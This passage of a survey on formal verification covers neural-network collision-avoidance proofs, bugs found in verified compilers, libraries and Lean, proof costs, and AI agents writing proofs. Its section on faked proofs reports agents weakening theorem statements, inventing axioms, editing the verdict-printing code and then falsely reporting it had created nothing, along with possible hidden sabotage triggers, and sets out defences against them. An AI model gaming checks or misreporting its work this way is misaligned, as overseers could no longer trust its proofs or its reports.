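| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
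| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

"Safe" means that the network's advice never leads to a near-collision if the encounter starts within the invariant. The analysis did not cover the advice "clear of conflict". When the researchers searched encounters with climbing or descending intruders, they found counterexamples even for the two networks in the table's first rows. The number of unsafe regions does not show how often an aircraft would enter one, since the regions differ in size and some situations may be very rare.

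In one counterexample, the pilot has been advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The network then advises the pilot to descend at that rate, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. Safe advice still exists when the network makes this change, so the near-collision is avoidable.

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer a simulated airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but their analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

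These networks had 270 ReLUs and were the largest the team had verified. Teuber and colleagues note that tools for local robustness sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs but examine only tiny parts of the input space. They also had trouble finding more examples, because few existing neural controllers are safe for an unlimited time.

### Other closed-loop methods

Some tools calculate every state the system could be in after one control step, then use that set as the starting point for the next. This method needs no envelope, but each step adds approximation error, so the guarantees typically last for seconds. That may be enough for a short manoeuvre, but not for a cruise controller, which has to remain safe however long the journey takes.

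Another approach is to train a second network as a safety certificate. The certificate marks out a set of states that contains no unsafe ones and that the system cannot leave, so it serves as the invariant. A verifier then has to prove both properties for every state. The 2026 competition includes certificates for nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables.

It also includes a controller for a simplified quadcopter that moves in two dimensions. The property is a form of stability in which a certain function of the quadcopter's state, similar to energy, must keep falling as the controller brings it back to rest. To make the problem easier for current tools, the designers replaced the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The proof therefore applies only to this approximation, and extending it to the original equations would also require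 bounding the network's approximation error.

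## Defects found in verified software

Every proof described so far leaves something out, so verified software can still have bugs. A bug can be in code that the proof doesn't cover, in the specification, in an assumption about the hardware or environment, or in the proof tools. The KRACK and Selfie attacks exploited gaps in what analysts had modelled, and seL4's cache fault came from a false assumption about hardware. Several teams have also searched verified systems for bugs and recorded where they found them.

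### CompCert and random testing

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute Inria wrote and proved correct in Rocq. Its theorem is a refinement, meaning that if compilation succeeds and the source program does nothing the C standard leaves undefined, the compiled program behaves only in ways the source program allows. The proof covers the compiler itself, so it holds for every program, whereas the translation validation used for seL4 has to check each binary separately.

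Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. This works only if a program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as signed overflow.

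"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" found that every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. The three-year study reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers.

Six of CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its front end, which the proof did not cover. One affected the expression −1 <= (1 && x). The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the expression should evaluate to 1. The code CompCert generated returned 0, as it would if −1 were treated as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295.

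Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. An instruction that reserves memory stores the amount in a 16-bit field, which cannot hold a value below −32,768. The model left out this limit, so CompCert could generate an instruction with −44,432 in that field. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected such values, as CompCert's developers had expected.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues could not find a program that the development version compiled incorrectly, despite running Csmith for about six CPU-years. Their tests found bugs in every other compiler's middle stage, which does most of the optimising, but none in CompCert's. This is good evidence that the proof prevented bugs. But Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or calls through function pointers, so the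 tests provide little evidence about how CompCert handles them.

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps data on several servers so that it survives the failure of one. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) examines three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, with 20,000 to 54,000 lines each. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no errors in the protocols that keep the servers consistent, although they looked specifically for them. They found 16 bugs elsewhere, mostly in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network.

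Verdi's server was written as if one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, but TCP can deliver a request in pieces, and a partial one crashed the server. A client could also ask for a key whose name contained a line break followed by a second command. The server carried out the second command, and afterwards a request for the first key returned the second key's value.

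Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. Fonseca and colleagues constructed this case:

1. Client A stores "NA" under a key, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key.
3. The network delivers A's first update again, and a server overwrites "Request" with "NA".
4. Client C sees the reply but not the request that caused it.

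Chapar's proof was supposed to rule this out. IronFleet's problem was a gap in its specification, which did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. A duplicated packet could therefore increase a counter twice, for example, without violating the specification.

### Timing channels and speculative execution

seL4's confidentiality theorem holds for a model without time. Roughly, let s ~ t mean that a program sees the same values in states s and t, even if they contain different secrets. The theorem guarantees that

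if s ~ t, s leads to s′ and t leads to t′, then s′ ~ t′.

A program with a clock can still learn a secret if the step from s takes longer than the step from t.

Caches cause many such differences. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache, and reading other data takes much longer. When one program's secret determines which data it loads, those data push another program's data out of the cache. The second program can then time its own reads to find out which of its data were removed.

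Meltdown and Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, use the same effect to read memory directly. Both rely on instructions that the processor runs early and then discards. In Meltdown, a program reads a forbidden byte b from the kernel's memory, then reads position 4,096 × b of its own array. The processor detects that the first read is illegal and discards both results, but the array entry stays in the cache. The program times a read at each of the 256 possible positions, and the fast one reveals b. Spectre instead makes the processor run the victim's own code past a check, such as a test that an array index is in range, so that this code leaves the trace in the cache.

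The Meltdown and Spectre attacks did not contradict seL4's theorem, which applies to a model where a forbidden read fails and discarded instructions leave nothing behind. On real hardware, the kernel keeps its own memory mapped in every address space, which Meltdown exploits. Meltdown mainly affected Intel processors, for which seL4 has only a functional correctness proof, but Spectre also affected many Arm processors.

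The seL4 researchers proposed a defence called time protection, which stops domains from sharing any hardware state that affects timing. The kernel can divide large caches between domains. In a cache with 2,048 sets of 64-byte lines, a page of 4,096 bytes covers 64 sets, so pages fall into 2,048/64 = 32 groups, and pages in different groups never compete for space. The kernel can give 16 groups to one domain and 16 to another. Whenever it switches domains, it clears the smaller caches and the branch predictor, which guesses what code will run next. Clearing takes longer if the last domain changed a lot of data, so the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next domain.

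A proof of time protection would have to show that everything affecting a domain's timing is either private to that domain or reset when the system switches domains. It would not have to predict how long anything takes. Some processors cannot reset all of that state, and the method does not prevent leaks between programs in the same domain.

### The dispute over libcrux

libcrux is a cryptographic library in Rust from Cryspen, the company that helped analyse Signal's post-quantum protocols. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026), which sells cryptographic audits, began publishing bugs in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. The main critic was Nadim Kobeissi, who had earlier worked on the TLS 1.3 proofs with Karthikeyan Bhargavan, now Cryspen's chief research scientist.

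Most of the bugs were in unverified code. In hpke-rs, a 32-bit message counter returned to zero after 2³² messages (about 4.3 billion), so the library reused values that must be unique. KRACK caused the same kind of failure in Wi-Fi. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports that a byte-order bug caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet.

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He took responsibility for one of the bugs outside it, in a fallback routine that had never run on the machines he tested. He added that in nine years of HACL*, the bugs users found had usually been in its 1,800 lines of unverified C, not in the 135,000 lines generated from verified code, although his team had twice had to correct a specification.

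Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which uses the name CE Labs for Cryspen, responded with three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. The simplest concerns decompression, which turns a d-bit number y back into a larger one. The standard requires

round(3,329y / 2ᵈ) = ⌊(3,329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The number 1,664 is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329. With d = 4 and y = 1, the standard gives 208 and the specification gives 312. Symbolic Software overstates the error slightly by claiming that the two disagree on every input. With d = 11 and y = 0, both give 0.

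The encryption specification also added polynomials in two incompatible representations. The third error was a lemma that 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. The Rust code was correct in all three places, so these errors did not put users' data at risk.

These defects survived because the build accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. By default, it skipped modules that took a long time to verify, and Symbolic Software found no automated job that turned the check on. Yet the project's status page listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification of all the code before Cryspen merges it, which is hard to reconcile with those settings.

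Bhargavan's claim holds if "verified code" means running code with a proof that a checker has accepted. But anyone relying on the status page would have trusted a proof that nobody had checked. Symbolic Software (2026) later reported two places where the running code for ML-DSA signatures departed from the standard, which Cryspen fixed. It also reported that the proofs for a faster version relied on a wrong specification. In a separate advisory reproduced by GCVE, a vulnerability database, Cryspen credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the bugs.

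Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure in both. The two projects differed considerably in how clearly they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether they ran the proofs automatically.

### An AI agent tests a verified library

lean-zip is the verified compression library whose theorem guarantees that decompressing compressed data returns the original. Ten AI agents wrote the code and its proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the kirancodes blog, describes how another agent, running on Claude, searched it for bugs in April 2026. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation first, in case the agent gave up on learning that the code was verified.

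The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. With n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger this overflow, which is the same mistake as in the midpoint formula.

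The agent also crashed lean-zip's archive reader, which has no proofs, using a file with a false stated size of several exabytes. The reader tried to reserve that much memory without checking the file's real size.

The absence of bugs found in the verified code is weaker evidence of the proofs' value than it may seem, because Lean's type system and array checks prevent most memory errors even in programs without theorems, and the blogger's tools mainly looked for crashes and memory faults rather than wrong output. Measuring what the proofs added would require running the same search on an unverified compression library written in Lean.

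### False proofs that Lean accepted

Fonseca and colleagues found three bugs in IronFleet's verification tools, two of which could make the tools approve incorrect programs. Proof assistants have a better record, but they have also had soundness bugs, which allow false statements to be proved. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions earlier ones in Isabelle and several other systems.

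Three such problems in Lean became known in the summer of 2026. On 22 July, Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where easier attacks were already possible.

The next defect was more serious. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, on 25 July. The conjecture states that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

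This bug worked even against the strict procedure that Lean recommends for proofs from untrusted sources. The usual safeguard is to recheck the proof with a program that other people wrote. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's kernel exists in several programming languages and that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Nanoda, an independent checker, did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Lean reports that Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both.

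Independent checkers protect much better against accidents than against deliberate attacks. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in 10,000 faulty proofs, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one faulty proof in 100 million. But someone who knows a bug in each can reliably write a faulty proof that both accept, and an AI agent that keeps trying until a proof passes might do the same without intending to deceive. Lean's advice is still to use external checkers, because they can catch some kernel bugs that Lean's own procedure misses.

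*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a defect in Lean that was outside the kernel. When a text function was used to extract one character at an extremely distant position, its logical definition returned an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits evaluated the same expression both ways to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any theorem follows from this contradiction, including Fermat's.

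That proof needed a command that trusts Lean's compiler. Lean lists this trust as an extra axiom when a user asks what a theorem depends on, so a reader would see it by making the same check needed to catch CryptoProver's invented axioms.

### Where the bugs were

The table sorts the defects by location. The row for CompCert leaves out a handful of compiler crashes.

| Study | Software | Location of defects |
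|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | CompCert | 6 in unverified code, 2 in the processor model |
| Fonseca and colleagues | IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | 11 in unverified code, 3 in verification tools, 2 in specifications |
| Kobeissi | libcrux, hpke-rs | 9 in unverified code, 4 in specifications and proofs |
| *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* | lean-zip | 1 in unverified code, 1 in Lean's runtime |

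None of these defects involved code violating a specification that a checker had confirmed it met. That is partly true by definition, because such a bug cannot exist if the checker and the assumptions are right. It is more useful to know whether verified code has fewer bugs than similar unverified code, but only the two older studies compared them. Yang and colleagues ran the same tests on ordinary compilers, and Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in the records of mature, unverified distributed systems.

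These systems are also few and are not a random sample. Developers tend to verify the parts that have a clear mathematical definition. Code that reads files or communicates over a network is messier and might have more bugs than those parts even if both had proofs. Critics also choose which systems to examine, and Kobeissi published much of his evidence during a public dispute with libcrux's developers.

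Even so, the results give testers a good idea of where to start. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that skips the verified code and focuses on the code connecting it to everything else, typically a few hundred lines. The toolkit automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found, though they already knew about those bugs when they designed it.

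## What made these cases tractable and what they cost

The seL4 team took about 20 person-years to verify a small kernel, while DeepMind's AlphaProof Code took four weeks to verify the core of Signal's library. The projects proved different properties of different software, so the difference in time only partly reflects a difference in effort. In the table, a dash marks a figure missing from the sources cited for that case.

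| Case | Property proved | Artefact | Size | Proof | Effort | Main assumptions | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | functional correctness | C code | 8,700 lines | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 20 person-years | compiler, boot code, assembly and hardware are correct | aircraft, spacecraft, connected devices |
| TLS 1.3, draft 21 | secret keys, authentication | protocol design | every handshake mode | mostly automatic | 3 months of modelling | perfect cryptography | web traffic |
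| EverCrypt | functional correctness, memory safety, secret independence | C and assembly | 43,000 lines | 124,000 lines, including specifications and code | – | F*, Z3 and the C compiler are correct | parts in Firefox, Python, WireGuard |
| SymCrypt | functional correctness, no run-time errors | Rust code | 16,680 lines | 237,160 lines of Lean | a few dollars per line of Rust | Rust compiler and translation to Lean are correct | partly in use at Microsoft |
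| Signal's library | secrecy, authentication | machine code | – | 6.5 million lines of Lean | 4 weeks | cryptographic routines and processor model are correct | one Linux build, not the phone apps |
| HACMS | correct kernel, memory-safe flight code | software of two aircraft | about 100,000 lines each | seL4's, reused | $18 million over 4.5 years | hardware is correct, authorised commands are legitimate | test flights |
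| ACAS X | following an advisory from its safe region prevents a near-collision | model of an encounter | 648 billion table entries to compare | – | – | straight flight, obedient pilot | check of a draft table |
| ACAS Xu | limits on each network's advice | 45 neural networks | 300 units each | solver's answers | seconds to days of computing | exact arithmetic | prototype |

### Why lines of proof are a poor measure

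Dividing lines of proof by lines of code gives about 23 to 1 for seL4 and 14 to 1 for SymCrypt. The lower ratio doesn't mean SymCrypt was easier to verify, because lines of Isabelle and Lean do different amounts of work, as do lines of C and Rust. The ratios also depend on what people count. SymCrypt's falls to about 7.5 to 1 if they count only the proofs in its Lean files, and seL4's rises to about 60 to 1 if they include the security proofs and later additions.

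The verified C compiler CompCert now exists in both Rocq and Lean, which allows a more direct comparison. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 149,038 lines for the relevant parts of the Rocq original and 391,963 for the Lean version, which has the same main theorem. The Lean count includes comments and blank lines, but the difference is still a reason to be wary of comparing ratios across languages.

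Line counts are also a poor guide to effort across projects. In *PROMISE*, Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026) report that the verified kernel CertiKOS has nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code, much like seL4. Yet Huang and colleagues list only 2 person-years for its multiprocessor version, whose developers could build on their own earlier kernel and on CompCert.

### Which conditions were necessary

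Seven conditions might explain why these projects succeeded: small size, a stable interface, a specification that experts agree on, code designed for proof, a narrow boundary with other software, reusable tools, and a sponsor willing to pay. Judging by these cases, a proof needs the narrow boundary, the sponsor, and a specification that somebody can write down. The other conditions made the work cheaper or the result more durable.

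It helps a great deal when experts already agree on what the software should do. Cryptographers can start from a published standard, while the seL4 team had to write its own specification and find ways to gain confidence in it. When people cannot state a goal precisely, they have to prove something narrower. Jeannin and colleagues could define a near-collision in terms of distance, but they did not try to prove that ACAS X interrupts pilots no more often than it should.

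The narrow boundary matters because people have to check the assumptions made there by other means. A cryptographic routine takes a few arrays and fills in another, and programs can reach seL4 only through its system calls. Engineers first had to create such boundaries in Little Bird's mission software.

Klein and colleagues estimate that verifying seL4 cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering for embedded systems, but less than full high-assurance certification. Proof therefore saved money for anyone who would otherwise have paid for such certification, but was hard to justify for most others. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could justify paying for verified cryptography because a single library serves a huge number of users.

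The strength of the property being proved and the quality of the tools can matter more than the number of lines of code. The survey by Huang and colleagues includes iFACTS, an air traffic control system with 250,000 lines that took more than 50 person-years of effort. The software for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, is smaller at 150,000 lines but took 250 person-years. In HACMS, the Ivory language made tens of thousands of lines memory-safe without a separate proof for each program.

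Code can be verified even if it wasn't written with proof in mind. Amazon verified assembly routines that its products already used, and AlphaProof Code worked from Signal's existing library. But designing code and proof together seems to save effort. Huang and colleagues list more than 3 person-years for about 700 lines of Amazon's existing TLS library, s2n, or fewer than 240 lines per person-year. The seL4 team managed about 435 lines per person-year. The comparison is rough because the properties and tools were different.

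Reusable tools mostly help the next project. Nearly half of the seL4 effort went into general tools and libraries, and the team expected a second kernel to take much less effort. A stable interface helps even later, by keeping finished proofs from going out of date. The work on the TLS 1.3 drafts shows that researchers can prove things about a protocol that is still changing, though their proofs may not stay current for long.

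### Upkeep, and how effort grows

When the code, the specification or the processor changes, someone has to repair the proof. For seL4, this has taken from less than a week to about a person-year per change. Rechecking a large proof can also be slow. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Isabelle can take more than a minute to process one step in the part of the seL4 proof that deals with C code.

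Proofs that rely on an SMT solver can also break after a harmless edit, and an engineer may then have to repair them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that changing a query can change the solver's response even when the query's meaning stays the same.

Klein and colleagues searched seL4's records for a way to predict the effort of a new proof. They left upkeep aside and found three relationships:

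- The size of the code for a kernel call grew in proportion to the size of its formal specification.
- The effort spent on a proof grew in proportion to its length.
- The length of a theorem's proof grew with the square of the size of its statement, measured as the number of distinct definitions it depends on.

Taken together, these suggest that

effort ∝ (size of specification)².

Doubling the specification would then quadruple the effort. Proving two independent parts of size n separately takes 2n² units of effort. If the parts are so entangled that engineers have to treat them as one specification of size 2n, the proof takes 4n² units, which is another reason to want narrow boundaries.

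The formula is too uncertain to use for a price quote. Its three relationships come from measurements of different things, and the constants vary widely between projects. The square law also fits well only after removing definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses, and nobody knows exactly which those are before writing the proof. In a wider study of about 200 Isabelle developments, the law fitted only about 50, although software proofs were prominent among them. A standard method for sizing software from its requirements, applied to seL4's user manual, did not even predict the amount of code. A manager who wants an estimate therefore needs a formal specification first.

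### Language models on seL4's lemmas

Several teams have tested language models on seL4 by removing the human proof of a theorem and asking a system to write a new one. The statement, the definitions and all earlier theorems stay in place, and Isabelle checks the result. In an earlier test of this kind, GPT-4 proved 27% of 340 theorems.

He and colleagues trained a small model to suggest one proof step at a time. The search works as follows:

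1. The model sees what remains to be proved and suggests 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each one. If a step fails, a program attempts a repair, for example by replacing the name of a lemma that doesn't exist with similar names that do.
3. Other tools discard any result that duplicates an earlier one or has a counterexample.
4. The system continues from the results the model rates most highly.
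5. If the search fails, Sledgehammer, Isabelle's link to automatic provers, tries to finish the 16 most promising attempts.

Discarding duplicate and false results saves a lot of work. For one basic theorem about overflow in signed arithmetic, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicates, and just over half of the rest led to false statements, which left roughly 2,250 worth pursuing.

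Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, instead trained a model to write the whole proof at once, with an explanation of each step. The model gets up to 256 attempts and receives the definitions and lemmas that the human proof used. In a test on 105 theorems, it proved 57 with those definitions and lemmas and 24 without them.

Ahn and colleagues' method needs no training. It searches existing proofs for steps that changed a similar goal in a similar way, then gives those steps to an ordinary language model.

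| System | Model | Human proofs used | Theorems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | none | none | about 2,800 | 40.3% proved |
| He and colleagues | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 26,081 seL4 theorems for training | about 2,800 | 77.6% proved |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | seL4 proofs for training, plus the lemmas each original proof used | 660 | 51.7% proved |
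| Ahn and colleagues | several, including GPT-3.5-Turbo | similar steps from existing proofs | a seL4 benchmark | up to 26 percentage points above earlier methods |

The methods were tested on different sets of theorems, so their percentages can't be used to rank them. The percentages also make the task look closer to solved than it is, because most of the theorems have short proofs. The 77.6% of theorems that He and colleagues proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. The success rate was about 20% for theorems whose human proofs were longer than 10 lines. The 341 proofs that Zhang and colleagues obtained contain 670 steps in total, about two each.

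He and colleagues also estimate that their system would save 71% of the effort of writing proofs. The estimate comes from a simulation in which the system receives the opening lines of a finished human proof and completes the rest. An engineer proving a new theorem would not know which opening lines lead to a proof. The 71% is also an average that counts a one-line proof as much as a hundred-line one.

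All of these tests leave out much of the work that made seL4 expensive, because people had already found the invariants and broken the argument into thousands of lemmas, each small enough to prove. But the models tested were small or fairly old, so newer ones may do better.

### CompCert in Lean

Wang and colleagues used newer models for a much larger task, translating CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean. One expert directed OpenAI's coding agents, first with GPT-5.6 Sol and later with GPT-6 Astra. The work took about six weeks, from 11 August to 24 September 2026.

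The agents began with the definitions and theorem statements and left most of the 4,908 proofs for later. Other agents then compared the translation with the original. Their first review found 1,091 theorems whose statements had become just "True". Such a theorem is trivial to prove and establishes nothing about the compiler. The files had built without errors, so nothing had revealed the problem before the review.

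After 11 rounds of review, the team froze the statements and had agents work on the proofs in parallel. When the expert stopped the automatic phase, 471 proofs remained, which agents finished in sessions with more human guidance.

A few incorrect statements had still gone unnoticed. One theorem about floating-point numbers stated that a number below the format's upper limit always fits the format. The translation had omitted the requirement that the precision be smaller than the maximum exponent. An agent found a counterexample with precision 2 and maximum exponent 1, and Lean confirmed it. The team could then correct the statement instead of searching for a proof that did not exist.

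The expert sent 1,071 messages, of which 951 organised the work and only 3 gave technical direction. The agents processed at least 83.5 billion tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), mostly by rereading stored context. About 59% of these tokens went into reviewing and repairing the definitions and statements.

In the six weeks, the agents translated an existing proof, and they had every invariant and intermediate theorem from the Rocq files. CompCert's first version took about three person-years, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the current one represents several dozen. There is no proof that the two versions agree. The evidence that they do comes from the reviews and from extensive testing, in which both compilers produced identical intermediate code for 18,807 programs at each of nine stages.

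A further experiment did require new proofs. GPT-6 Astra had 24 hours of working time to make the compiled programs run faster without losing the correctness theorem. It added three optimisations, one of which swaps neighbouring instructions that do not affect each other. Suppose the original program computes r₁ = a + b and then r₂ = c + d, while the optimised one computes them in the opposite order. The two programs hold different values after the first instruction and agree again after the second. The proof has to track this temporary difference, including when the program jumps straight to the second instruction from elsewhere.

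Programs built with the resulting compiler took 11.7% less time to run than with the original CompCert, though compiling them took about twice as long. The same model achieved a 2.3% reduction when it worked on the Rocq version. With only one run in each language, this is weak evidence that Lean suits agents better. The experiment is stronger evidence that the agent could keep repairing a large proof as the code changed, because in Lean it produced 106 versions of the compiler that passed every proof.

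### Verified checkers written by agents

Philipp had agents write all the code, specifications and proofs for a set of new programs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

The programs check the answers of automatic solvers. As with neural network verifiers, the hard answer to check is that no solution exists, so the solver has to supply a certificate for it. Take these four conditions on two true-or-false values:

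1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate needs two steps. The first derives x from conditions 1 and 2, because if x were false, condition 1 would require y and condition 2 would forbid it. The second derives a contradiction, because when x is true, condition 3 requires y and condition 4 forbids it. A checker only has to follow these steps, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

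The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust, and for most kinds of certificate they built two separate checkers. The simplest checker has 7,677 lines of Rust, but its main theorem fits on one line: if the checker accepts, no values satisfy the formula in the input file. A reviewer has to read that theorem and the definitions it uses, such as how a file represents a formula. The trusted base also includes some unverified code for reading input files. No person read that code either, so confidence in it depends on tests.

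The project first used the checkers on Verus, the tool that had verified the Rust code and that relies on the solver Z3. They confirmed all 3,726 answers that Verus had needed for 20 packages. Those packages were the checkers themselves and the project's own examples, so results might be worse on other people's code. The project also found errors in five solvers and three existing proof checkers.

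This work is the best evidence here that agents can produce substantial new verified software, because unlike the seL4 tests and the CompCert translation, it did not start from a finished proof of the same programs. However, people had already designed some of the certificate formats and built verified checkers for the simplest kind. The checkers are also unusually well suited to proof because they have a short specification and a single input and output.

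### Faked proofs and how to catch them

An agent judged only by whether the checker accepts its proof has an incentive to pass without proving the intended theorem. It can weaken the statement, add a convenient axiom, or use a command that makes the tool assume a statement without proof, even a contradiction. Philipp cites one project in which a model learned to use such a command, and another that had to reject 12% of its proof attempts as unsafe. CryptoProver's agent invented false axioms.

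It is often impossible to tell whether an agent cheated or made a mistake, and the 1,091 empty statements in the CompCert translation could have been mistakes. The same safeguards work in both cases:

- **Freeze the statements.** The agents that write the proofs must not be able to change what they are proving.
- **List every assumption.** Wang and colleagues traced the axioms behind 75,348 declarations and found only Lean's three standard ones.
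- **Repeat the check independently.** Philipp had a separate agent rebuild everything from a clean copy, because an agent's report on its own work is poor evidence.
- **Break the program on purpose.** If someone introduces a bug and the proof still passes, the specification may have a gap. In Philipp's project, verification caught 396 of 492 such changes. Many of the others were harmless, but some affected the unverified code that prints the verdict. One altered checker printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate.

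Philipp then tested the safeguards with planted defects. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary software that enforced the rules had six gaps. Philipp closed them and repeated the attacks. All of them failed, though new attacks might succeed. In an earlier trial, an agent playing the attacker had changed the code that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing.

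The safeguards run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could disable them. Almost all the agents, including the reviewers, also used the same model, so they may overlook the same mistakes. Separate proof tools limit this problem for proofs, but nothing comparable protects the specifications.

### What cheaper proofs change

If agents can write and repair proofs at low cost, it matters much less that code is small and designed for proof, interfaces can change more often, and a sponsor needs less money and fewer specialists. The narrow boundary is still necessary, because a proof about a component doesn't establish that the software and hardware around it behave as assumed.

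People also still have to decide what to prove, and checking that decision has not sped up as much as the rest of the work. The Signal proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need 260 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read them. The agents took four weeks to do everything else. SymCrypt's core specifications, at 2,827 lines, would take less than a week to read, largely because they follow published standards that cryptographers had already examined.

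Even a short specification can leave room for sabotage. Philipp's simplest one requires that every formula the checker accepts as unsatisfiable is in fact unsatisfiable. It does not require the checker to accept valid certificates. An agent could therefore add a hidden trigger that makes the checker reject some valid ones, and every proof would still pass. To rule that out, a reviewer would have to notice the omission and ask for a second theorem, that the checker accepts every valid certificate.

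## Putting a learned component inside a verified system

Direct proofs about neural networks work best when the network is small and takes a few numbers as input, as the ACAS Xu networks do. A network that steers by camera is much larger, and nobody has a precise mathematical description of every picture it might receive. Engineers can leave such a network unverified and instead prove that the rest of the system stops the network's mistakes from causing harm.

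### The Simplex architecture

The usual way to put a learned component inside a verified system is the Simplex architecture, which pairs the unproved controller with a simple fallback controller. A run-time monitor selects which one runs the system. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running.

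The proof has to show that the monitor always hands control to the fallback early enough, and that the fallback then keeps the system safe. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing it.

The argument fails if a fault in the learned component can overwrite the monitor's memory or use up all the processor time. A kernel such as seL4 can protect the memory, as it did on the HACMS helicopter, and the time limits in seL4's mixed-criticality variant can guarantee the monitor time to run.

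The fallback depends on the machine, because a car can usually brake to a halt but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

Proving a fallback safe can be difficult, and *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) proposes a design that doesn't require such a proof. At every step the fallback proposes a complete plan, such as holding the current speed for half a second and then braking to a halt. The monitor checks the plan against a model of the vehicle and stores it if it is safe. If a later plan fails the check, the vehicle follows the stored one. A faulty fallback can then cause needless stops but not a crash, provided the model is right and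 the vehicle started with a safe plan.

### A worked example: when to brake

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow the vehicle by 5 m/s every second. To stop, it needs

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

The monitor therefore lets the learned controller drive only while the obstacle is more than 50 metres away, and otherwise applies the brakes. If the vehicle never exceeds 20 m/s and the monitor checks continuously, the learned controller cannot cause a collision.

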